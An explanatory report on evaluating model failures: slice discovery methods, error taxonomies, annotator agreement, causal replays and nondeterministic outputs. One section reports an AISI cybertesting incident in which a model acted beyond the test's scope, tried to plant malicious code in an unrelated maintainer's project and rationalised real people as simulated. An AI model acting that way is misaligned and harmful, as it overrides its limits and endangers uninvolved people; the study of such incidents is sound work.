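Thirteen subgroups passed. The model performed worst on the 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, for whom the AUROC was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.84). The AUROC was 0.91 for patients with sepsis but 0.85 for those who also had anaemia. Nine of the 13 subgroups are defined by more than one feature, so a table that split patients by one feature at a time would not have shown them.

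Part of the gap may arise because the overall AUROC includes many easy comparisons between a very ill patient and a fairly healthy one, while a group in which everyone is seriously ill offers few of these. But when Subbaswamy and colleagues retrained the model with more data from the worst subgroup, its AUROC there rose to the level of many of the other 12 subgroups, and its overall performance improved slightly.

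The study also compared AFISP with SliceFinder, an older program that tries every combination. SliceFinder tested 34,716 slices of one or two features and reported that the model performed poorly on 748, including the 13 from AFISP. In a simulation with one planted subgroup, SliceFinder found it in about 95% of 50 trials and AFISP in 83%. The exhaustive search is therefore the safer choice when there are few features, but someone has to read 748 overlapping descriptions. AFISP's 13 subgroups also overlap, since eight involve a nonspecific lung disease or acute respiratory failure, so they don't represent 13 separate failure modes.

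### Properties nobody recorded

Neither program can find a group defined by a feature missing from the data. For example, some models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays learned to rely on the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. These models often failed on patients without a drain, who had not yet been treated and for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. Hospital records may not indicate whether a drain is visible in the image.

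Researchers call the search for such groups slice discovery. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, state the problem as follows. Take a fixed model *f* and a set of labelled inputs that it did not train on, since a model may make almost no mistakes on its training data. Then find a slice *S* for which

E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | S] > E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] + ε

and which is as coherent as possible. *X* is an input, *Y* is its correct label, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the model's output is. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, the expected loss E is simply the error rate. The scanned letters, at 15% against an average of 5%, meet the condition for any margin ε below 10 percentage points.

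A coherent slice is one that a person can recognise and describe. Without the requirement of coherence, the problem would be trivial, because the hospital's 100 errors already form a set with a 100% error rate. But nobody could use that set to work out which letters to worry about next week. Coherence is hard to express mathematically, and the methods differ mainly in what they use as a substitute for it.

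### How Domino works

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, proposed one of the best-known methods, mainly for images. It has three steps.

The first step turns every input into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar inputs have embeddings that are close together. For this, Domino uses a model such as CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions and embeds images and text in the same space. The embedding of a photograph of a snowy road is therefore close to that of the words "snowy road".

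The second step sorts the inputs into groups with a mixture model, a statistical model which assumes that each input came from one of several hidden groups. Ordinary clustering would use only the embeddings. Domino also uses the correct labels and the model's predictions, so that a group tends to contain one type of error, such as photographs of empty sky that a classifier labels "bird". It chooses the groups that maximise

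Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here *i* runs over the inputs and *j* over the groups. P(Sⱼ) is the share of inputs in group *j*, and the other three terms are the chances that a member of the group has the embedding zᵢ, the label yᵢ and the prediction ŷᵢ. When the exponent γ is 0, the groups depend only on similarity, and as γ grows, the type of error matters more.

The third step finds a phrase to describe each group. Domino averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. The result is the direction in which the group differs from other members of its class. Domino then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best fits that direction. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of bird photographs might be "bird".

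Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on models whose weak slices they already knew. They built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each setting, a subgroup was rare in the training data, the label was correlated with an irrelevant feature, or one subgroup had many wrong labels. Domino found the weak slice in 36% of settings, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. On photographs, Domino ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness.

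These results were good for 2022, but Domino still missed almost two thirds of the weaknesses that the researchers had planted. The researchers warned that such a tool could give users a false sense of security. On photographs with an irrelevant feature, Domino also did worse than a simple baseline that sorts inputs by their correct and predicted labels.

### Other ways to group errors

Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, uses the final internal layer of the tested model, where inputs that the model treats alike lie close together, so it doesn't need an outside model like CLIP. It looks for the region above a minimum size with the highest average loss, then reduces the losses in that region and searches for the next one. On a model that guessed gender from faces, the regions included faces in profile, young children and faces in shadow. On a language model tested with supposedly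 English text, Spotlight found passages in Spanish. The user has to choose the minimum size by trial, because very small regions had no clear theme and very large ones included too many inputs that the model handled correctly.

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) presents InfEmbed, a method that uses the training data to group errors that are "wrong for the same reason". It estimates how the loss on a test case would change if the model had trained without a given training example, then groups test cases that the same training examples helped or harmed. InfEmbed was more precise than Domino in eight of nine comparisons on Domino's own test settings.

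The slices that InfEmbed finds can contain labelling errors as well as model errors. On a news classifier, it found 45 business articles that the model had all classified as "world", perhaps because they mentioned foreign countries. In another slice, of 139 articles, the model's predictions matched the labels only 3% of the time. Many of these articles were reports on technology companies' profits and products, which the model had classified as "business" but which were labelled "science/technology", so the labels were probably wrong.

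Yu and colleagues measure a slice's coherence directly, by linking each input to its nearest neighbours and dividing the number of links that stay inside the slice by the number of inputs in it. They call this measure manifold compactness, and their program looks for the slice with the best combination of high loss and many internal links. On 886 of the planted image settings, between 47% and 61% of the ten top-ranked members of its slices belonged to the planted group, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. On a text classifier for toxic comments, the method found a slice of toxic comments of which the classifier detected only 25%, compared with 61% of toxic comments overall.

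The choice of embedding limits what any of these methods can find. If the hospital embedded only the words that its software extracted from each page, a scanned letter might differ from other letters only in a few misread words. *CB-SLICE*, a 2026 paper on slice discovery, raises a related problem with descriptions. When an outside model describes a slice, the description may not match how the tested model reaches its decisions.

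### Do people draw the right conclusions?

Tests with planted slices show whether a program can recover a known group. An evaluator, however, has to work out what the inputs in a group have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this.

The researchers trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and recruited 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. They prepared 60 groups of photographs, called slices, showing aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. Twenty slices came from Domino and 20 from a similar program, PlaneSpot. The last 20 were random samples of photographs in which the model had missed the object. Each student saw 12 slices without knowing where they came from, and guessed for each one what kind of photograph the model did badly on. Three students saw each slice,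 which gave 180 guesses.

The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each description, whether or not the model had been right about them. They counted a guess as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on typical photographs of the same object. They found enough photographs to judge 136 of the guesses.

| Source of the slice | Correct guesses |
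|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Domino helped, but more than a quarter of the guesses based on its slices were still wrong. All three students gave the same description for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, such as one showing broccoli on pizza, and each gave a different description for 30% of the slices.

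Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when a slice looked coherent. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. The study was small, and experts who know their own data might do better than students looking at holiday photographs. But experts would face the same difficulty with how the programs choose slices.

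### Testing the complete group

Johnson and colleagues suspect that slices mislead because the programs look for errors. Suppose that 200 of the hospital's letters mention diabetes and the model gets 10 of them wrong. That is 5%, the same as its overall error rate. A program that looks for similar letters with many errors might return those 10 and two other diabetes letters that the model got right. Anyone who saw this slice, with its error rate of 83%, would conclude that the model can't handle diabetes. The slice leaves out the other 188 letters, all of which the model got right.

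The remedy is to treat the description as a hypothesis and test it on every input that fits, including those the model handled correctly. The hospital already did this for scanned letters, since its 15% figure covers all 300 of them. When nobody has labelled the inputs for a concept, someone first has to find all those that fit it, and keyword searches often miss some. In a set of hotel reviews, Yang and colleagues found that the word "location" appeared in only 6% of the reviews about location. A longer list of search terms, which they wrote after reading 30% of those reviews, still found only 65% of them.

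Semantic slicing has a language model read every input and answer a question such as "Is the text related to location?" The inputs that get a yes form the slice, whether the tested model got them right or wrong. A test of SemSlicer, a semantic slicing tool, covered 26 groups in four datasets with known group labels. The tested models did significantly worse than average on seven of the groups. SemSlicer's slices revealed all seven and produced one false alarm.

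This worked even though the slices were imperfect. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 72%, and much lower for some small groups. Labelling 6,000 comments for one concept cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators. The user still has to choose the right concept. A researcher who asked for texts about gender received many that merely contained words like "she", and realised that the relevant texts were about unequal power between men and women.

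Slice discovery can suggest that the model performs poorly on inputs involving diabetes, and semantic slicing can then show that the suggestion is wrong.

### Slices for language models

Most of this work concerned classifiers, which do one kind of task with a fixed set of labels. *BehaviorBox*, a 2025 paper on comparing language models, notes that slice finding had focused on images and a few narrow language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. But a benchmark for language models may contain thousands of questions that call for different skills.

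*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts such questions by skill. A language model writes a short description of the skill that each question tests. A clustering program then groups similar descriptions and repeatedly divides each group, forming a tree with single questions at the ends. A language model names each branch. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those applying trigonometry to geometric figures.

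EvalTree reports a branch as a weakness if accuracy on it, and on each of its larger sub-branches, is significantly below a threshold that the user sets. Checking the sub-branches keeps the description specific. For example, "algebra" would be too broad if a model does well at basic arithmetic operations and badly at abstract algebra. Zeng and colleagues tested whether identifying the weaknesses was useful by generating extra training questions aimed at them. In mathematics, these questions raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as the same number of general mathematics questions.

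On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a category of requests about inclusive and ethical communication. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused, so the low ranking did not show a fault in the model.

Another approach starts from a single error. When asked for a one-word answer, GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London, possibly because it associates cold places with the north. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a program to find other cases that might fit the same pattern, which a person then checks. For example, GPT-5 also answered that Paris is south of Ulaanbaatar, although it is slightly further north. The program mostly selects the cases it classifies with the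 least confidence, because the person's answers on those improve it more.

In an experiment with toxic comments, a program identified the members of one slice, or subset of the data, with 85.8% accuracy after a person had labelled 250 of 12,504 comments. Slices about an identity, such as comments on Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, but for some slices based on readers' reactions, such as "sad", the program's results barely improved with almost 1,000. People had defined all these slices in advance, so the experiment shows that the program can find more members of a known slice but does not test whether it can discover new slices.

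When many slices are tested, some will have high error rates by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) addresses this by comparing each slice with randomly shuffled groups of the same size and then checking it on questions that had been set aside. In a test of 160 questions about documents full of linked tables, Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong on 65% of the questions that required a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the others. This pattern passed both checks, as did five others, four of which were combinations or variants of the same difficulty.

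Repantis and colleagues confirmed no patterns in samples from two public benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that the errors were random because the samples had only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations of that size, the procedure confirmed a real gap of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The hospital's gap between scanned and typed letters is about 12 points, so a test with 150 letters instead of 2,000 could easily have missed it.

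## Sorting errors by cause and testing the cause

The hospital's model fails on 15% of scanned letters but only 3.2% of typed ones. The comparison does not explain the difference. The software that extracts text from each page may misread words, or the practices that still send scans may write shorter letters, in which case better scanning would not help. To choose a remedy, the hospital has to sort the failures by apparent cause, then change that cause and run the model again.

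### Building an error taxonomy

An error taxonomy is a list of error categories with a definition for each. Analysts often build one by reading a sample of failures and writing a short label for each in their own words, such as "overlooked the patient's age". They then merge labels that mean the same thing into categories and define each category. Two or more people label the failures again, separately and using only the definitions. If they often disagree, the definitions are probably vague or overlapping, and the analysts revise them.

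The percentage of matching labels is a poor measure of agreement, because two people would sometimes match even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of failures on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. Kappa is 1 when they agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

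Suppose two people sort 100 failures into "misread the input" and "other" and agree on 80. If each uses "misread the input" 50 times, they would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. Now suppose each uses "misread the input" only 10 times, and never for the same failure. They still agree on 80, all labelled "other", but they would agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is about −0.11.

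### MAST, a taxonomy for teams of agents

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built a taxonomy for multi-agent systems, in which several language models share a task. For example, one agent may write a program while another reviews it. The researchers developed the taxonomy, called MAST, from 150 transcripts with the help of expert annotators. It has 14 failure modes in three groups. In an earlier version of the paper, based on just over 200 transcripts, the groups had these shares:

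| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 42% | An agent disobeys the task instructions, repeats a step or loses the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | An agent restarts the conversation, doesn't ask for clarification or ignores another agent's input |
| Checking the result | about 21% | |

Cemri and colleagues report that the annotators reached a kappa of about 0.88, which is high for 14 categories. But people who have worked on a set of definitions together tend to apply them alike, so newcomers might agree less. The public dataset is much larger than the sample behind the taxonomy, with 1,642 annotated transcripts from seven software frameworks, according to *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark that reuses them.

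A taxonomy also reflects the systems its builders studied. The agents studied to build MAST shared a workspace and a program that coordinated them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep their own private information, and finds that three MAST modes, including the loss of conversation history, do not occur among them. Such teams also fail in ways that MAST has no category for, such as when one agent has a useful capability that the others never discover.

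### Agreement on the cause is lower

Naming the kind of failure is easier than naming the step that caused it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators read failed runs of multi-agent systems and identified the agent responsible and the decisive step. Before discussing the uncertain cases, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure similar to kappa) of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed those cases until everyone agreed, so the unanimous final labels don't show how well they agreed independently.

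Other studies found less agreement. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators marked every step they thought had contributed to a failure. Of the steps that at least one annotator marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because a failure can have several causes. If one agent gives an incomplete instruction and another doesn't ask about it, correcting either step could have prevented the failure.

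Even unanimous labels can be wrong. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 536 cases, and a fourth reread the evidence and made the final decision. The final annotation matched all three earlier ones in 35% of cases and none of them in 19%. In 16 instances, the fourth annotator removed a category that all three had chosen.

Models disagree about causes too. In *BenchTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled agents' failures on six kinds of task, including text adventures and online shopping. Their agreement on the failure mode, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.23 to 0.64, although the comparison covered only failures that both models had independently rated as important.

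### How ErrorMap labels errors automatically

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues designed ErrorMap to build a taxonomy with language models instead of human readers. It has two stages.

In the first stage, an analyst model receives a question that another model answered incorrectly, that model's answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires and checks the incorrect answer against each requirement, quoting the relevant passages. It then identifies the first major error and gives it a short label. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues chose the first error because later mistakes often follow from it.

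One question was to find all positive whole numbers a, b and c that satisfy a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The only solution is 10, 10 and 1, and the answer key lists its three orders. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite found all three orders in its working but gave only one as its final answer. The analyst model labelled this error "Incomplete solution set".

In the second stage, a model reads a batch of these labels, with how often each occurs, and proposes categories. It revises the categories as it reads more batches, reviews the final list and assigns each error to one category. It can repeat the process within a category to create subcategories. For example, "computation error" contains "formula misapplication", which contains "spatial geometry error".

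The researchers used ErrorMap to create ErrorAtlas, a general taxonomy of language model errors. They took results from 83 models on 35 datasets and sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in all. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b analysed them and produced 17 categories. The most common was "missing required element" (15.6%), followed by "specification misinterpretation" (11.5%) and "logical reasoning error" (9.1%).

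These percentages depend on which datasets were chosen. Fourteen of the 35 test whether a model calls software functions correctly, which is a small part of what most people use language models for. The frequent omissions still deserve attention, because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found little earlier research on them. They also match Wu and colleagues' finding that most severe errors in medical advice were omissions.

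### Were 44% of the errors unrelated to reasoning?

Three of the datasets, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, are known for demanding difficult reasoning. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues attributed about 44% of the errors on them mainly to more technical problems, such as miscalculations or missing elements, rather than to reasoning. If this is right, a low score on these tests is weaker evidence of poor reasoning than it seems.

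The figure depends heavily on what counts as reasoning. The paper's table lists 2,744 errors on the three datasets, and the 44% follows if four of the categories count as reasoning. Other groupings give very different results:

| Categories counted as reasoning | Share of all other errors |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning, incomplete reasoning | 62% |
| The same two, plus incorrect identification and specification misinterpretation | 44% |
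| The same four, plus computation | 22% |

The last grouping is defensible, because ErrorAtlas includes "faulty derivations" in its definition of computation errors, and deriving a result is a form of reasoning. The analyst model's instructions may also have increased the number of reasoning errors counted. They required it to describe weaknesses in the evaluated model's thinking rather than in technical execution, and to replace labels such as "wrong multiple choice selection" with an underlying reasoning error.

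### What the 92% accuracy means

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested the labels in ErrorAtlas by showing another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, errors with two labels each: the one ErrorMap had assigned and a random alternative from the taxonomy. The model chose the assigned label as the better fit in 92% of cases, which they report as the labels' accuracy.

This is an easy test. Guessing would score 50%, and the random alternative is often absurd, such as "unit conversion error" for a question about history. If ErrorMap always assigned the second-best of the 17 labels, a perfect judge would reject its label only when the random alternative was the best one, which would happen one time in 16. ErrorMap would therefore score 94%. Its labels are probably better than that, since the judge also makes mistakes, but a result of 92% doesn't rule out the possibility that they are always second-best.

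The researchers checked the first stage by asking the same judge model whether each analysis correctly explained the error. It accepted 91.1% of the analyses, but a judge that sees a plausible explanation may accept it without considering others. ErrorMap's totals for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro also resembled those of an earlier manual analysis, though two analysts can have similar totals and still disagree about many individual errors.

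A harder test is to have two judges choose from the full list without seeing each other's labels. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) did this in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, using wrong answers that leading models gave on Spain's entrance examinations for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Claude Opus sorted 253 answers into eight human-written categories, attributing 39.1% to gaps in knowledge and 26.9% to faulty reasoning. Claude Sonnet then labelled 231 of the same answers, and the kappa between the two judges was 0.43.

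If Sonnet used each category about as often as Opus did, a kappa of 0.43 means they agreed on roughly 58% of the answers. The two judges come from the same developer and may share biases, so a model from another company might agree even less. Three judges reached a kappa of 0.76, but on a set of only 59 errors, all from the medical and nursing examinations.

The judges also disagreed about which errors could harm a patient. Opus marked 6.3% of the errors as potentially harmful and Sonnet marked 11.7%, with a kappa of 0.38. No clinician checked any of the labels, and García-Hidalgo and colleagues present the audit as exploratory. It is therefore not a sound basis for a developer to decide whether a model needs more medical knowledge or better reasoning.

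### A label is a hypothesis about the cause

An error label may not identify the cause, even when everyone agrees on the label. "Incomplete solution set" accurately describes the answer to the equation, but the model may have treated the three orders as one solution, or it may tend to end with a single result. Rewording the question to ask for every order would help in the first case but perhaps not in the second. The model's own explanation doesn't establish the cause either, because it may not reflect how the model reached the answer.

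Something caused a failure if the model would have been right, or right more often, without it. Testing a suspected cause requires changing the input, the instructions or the tools.

Testing the cause of errors can contradict the labels given to them. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 language models on 2,756 real cases from online medical communities. It attributed 35% to 48% of the errors to a failure to apply medical knowledge to the particular patient, and identified this as the main weakness, rather than a lack of factual knowledge. But models given relevant medical texts regained much of their lost performance, which Yan and colleagues took to mean that the failures came from gaps in knowledge after all. The test is not conclusive, because a medical text can both supply a missing fact and explain which patients it applies to, but it does show that the labels alone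 were a poor guide to what would help.

### Adding and removing a suspected cause

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) presents a framework for explaining how language models reason. It defines a failure mode as a condition that makes a wrong answer more likely and that a researcher can add or remove. This is stricter than the usual meaning, a recurring way of failing, because it requires evidence from this kind of test that the condition has an effect.

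Within a group of similar questions, a language model compares each wrong solution with a correct one, finds where they diverge and proposes a condition that might explain the divergence. It then merges similar proposals into a short list. Next, the method adds these conditions to questions that the tested model solved and removes them from questions that it failed. If a change alters the right answer, the method works out the new answer before grading.

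Testing in both directions is useful because removing a condition might fix the failed questions only by making them easier. If adding the condition to solved questions also makes the model fail, that is stronger evidence that the condition matters.

Several conditions may act together, so TRUE uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. The value for condition fᵢ, out of a set F of K conditions, is

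φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K!] · [v(S ∪ {fᵢ}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other conditions, including the empty set. Here |S| is the number of conditions in S, and v(S) is the model's accuracy when exactly those conditions are present. The second bracket is the change in accuracy from adding fᵢ to S, and the first bracket is the weight of that change in the average.

A hypothetical model solves 90% of a set of word problems. Its accuracy drops to 80% when the question includes an irrelevant number, to 85% when the units are changed, and to 55% with both. The irrelevant number lowers accuracy by 10 points on its own and by 30 when the units are also changed, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, −20 points. The change of units lowers accuracy by 5 points on its own and by 25 when the irrelevant number is also present, which averages to −15. The two values add up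 to the full loss of 35 points. A researcher who tested each condition only on its own would have found losses totalling 15 points and missed the interaction.

TRUE assigns values only to the conditions on the list, so it can't identify a cause that nobody proposed. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from 4 with two conditions to 32 with five. When a language model rewrites a question to remove one condition, it may also change something else, such as the question's length.

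### Replaying an incident with different information

The same reasoning applies to agents, which may fail late in a long run. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. It did so in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

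During that run, the model called the people it was targeting "personas". An obvious explanation is mistaken identity, meaning that the model took a real person for part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation for AISI in October (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

Software for long tasks periodically condenses an agent's earlier work into a summary, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a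 real person and whether it was within scope.

With about four added statements, the model began to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 statements. If mistaken identity were the whole explanation, correcting the mistake should have made attacks less common.

The researchers then kept the 16 statements and added a section telling the model not to attack. The model still attacked, but in only 3 of 25 samples. The prohibition therefore changed the model's behavior far more than information about the victim did, although a safeguard that fails in 12% of samples would be inadequate for actions this serious.

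Järviniemi and colleagues propose another cause, "motivated reasoning", in which the model's reasoning favours conclusions that let it carry on with its task. They compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than any other model tested. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers also use these files.

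This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't test it in the way that the replays tested mistaken identity. The researchers suspect that training favours task completion, but they could not change the training and rerun the model, and they describe their evidence as relatively indirect. The model's answers to direct questions may also differ from what it assumes while working. The wording of the question mattered for some models. Six of the seven tested often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

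Comparing model versions is less informative than a replay because versions differ in many ways. In a second experiment with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. However, newer Anthropic models also recognised much more often that they might be in a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that the newer models don't recognise as tests.

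### Rerunning the 45 scanned letters

The invented hospital can test its explanation more easily. A specialist has labelled the 45 failed scanned letters "misread text". A clerk retypes all 45 word for word, and the hospital gives the typed versions to the model. It also reruns the original scans unchanged.

| Second run of the 45 failed letters | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Same scan** | 5 | 40 |
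| **Typed text** | 36 | 9 |

The unchanged rerun is needed because the model's output can vary from run to run, and the hospital picked these letters because the model had failed on them once. A second attempt could correct some of those failures even with the letters unchanged. Based on the unchanged rerun, about five failures were of this kind, so the estimated effect of typing the letters is 31 of the 45 failures, or 69%, rather than 36, or 80%. If the model had got 30 letters right on the unchanged rerun, getting 36 right with typed letters would have been weak evidence that the scans caused the failures.

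If a model always gives the same output for the same input, every letter it got wrong will be wrong again on the unchanged rerun. The hospital should still do this rerun, because it would also show whether something else, such as the model version or its settings, had changed since the first test. Repeating both versions of the rerun several times, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues did with their asthma case, would make the estimate more reliable.

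The result is evidence against letter length as the cause, since a retyped letter is as short as the original. The model still gets nine letters wrong when they are retyped, close to the 10 errors expected if it did as well on scans as on typed letters. These nine errors probably have the same causes as the failures on typed letters, and better scanning won't fix them.

Retyping corrects misread words, but it also removes stamps, handwritten margin notes and the page layout, so "misread text" is still not fully confirmed as the cause. To test misread words alone, the hospital can correct only those words in the text its software extracted from each scan, then run the model on the corrected text. It can also print and scan typed letters that the model sorted correctly. If many of these now fail, but few fail when the unchanged originals are rerun, scanning can cause errors even in letters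 from practices that normally send typed text.

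## Different answers to the same question

When the invented hospital reran the 45 failed scans unchanged, its model got five of them right, so something other than the letters must have varied between the runs. A model may also give the same answer on every run but change it when someone rewords the question. Evaluators can't detect either problem if they ask each question only once, in one wording.

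### Why the output changes when the input does not

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always give the same output.

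Language models often give different answers to the same question, even at temperature 0. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described sending a Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

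The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away when it is added to 10²⁰, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

The order of additions changes mainly because servers process several users' requests together, and the software divides up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because a graphics processor does many additions at once and combines them as they finish, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor, the result was always the same.

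After the researchers replaced the routines responsible, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the new routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version built on this work.

Rounding errors are tiny, so they change the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there. A model that reasons at length has more chances of a near tie. The researchers ran one small reasoning model at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy was about 9 percentage points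 on AIME'24, a mathematics test with only 30 questions, and about 1 point on a test with 500 questions.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes a separate remedy for each of these two sources of variation. Fixing the seed, the number that determines the random choices, makes sampling repeatable, and software whose results do not depend on batch size makes the arithmetic repeatable. Neither makes the model more accurate. If a model labels a letter urgent in 60% of runs, a fixed seed gives the same label every time and hides how close the decision was. Evaluators who want to know how stable a model is should let its output vary and count how often each answer appears.

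### Measuring repeated success

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent. The chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one is right, called pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the chance that all *k* are right, called pass^k, is

pass^k = pᵏ

Two hypothetical models both score 90% in a single run. Model X has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, while Model Y always answers the same 90% of the questions correctly and always gets the other 10% wrong.

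| | Single run | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model X** | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| **Model Y** | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Repeated runs separate random failures from systematic ones. A majority vote across runs would help X, which fails on different questions each time. Y fails on the same questions every time, so the evaluator should look for what those questions have in common.

Evaluators have to calculate pass^k for each question and then average the results, because raising the overall score to the fourth power would wrongly give 66% for Y as well. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds that pᵏ holds only for independent runs and that real agents often deviate from it. For example, one website outage could spoil several runs in a row.

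Since nobody knows *p*, evaluators run the model *n* times on each question and count the *c* correct answers. They then calculate how often a random choice of *k* of those runs would contain only correct answers, or at least one:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If a model is right in five of six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four runs, and five of them contain only correct answers. Its pass^4 on that question is one third, and its pass@4 is 1. *WRIT* (2026) uses the pass^k formula to score customer-service agents and credits it to the 2024 paper that introduced τ-bench.

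A few runs can't prove that a failure is systematic. A model with a 20% chance of answering correctly on each run has about a 26% chance of failing six runs in a row.

Consistency is different from accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures the consistency of an agent's outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the observed success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1.

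### Agents that succeed only sometimes

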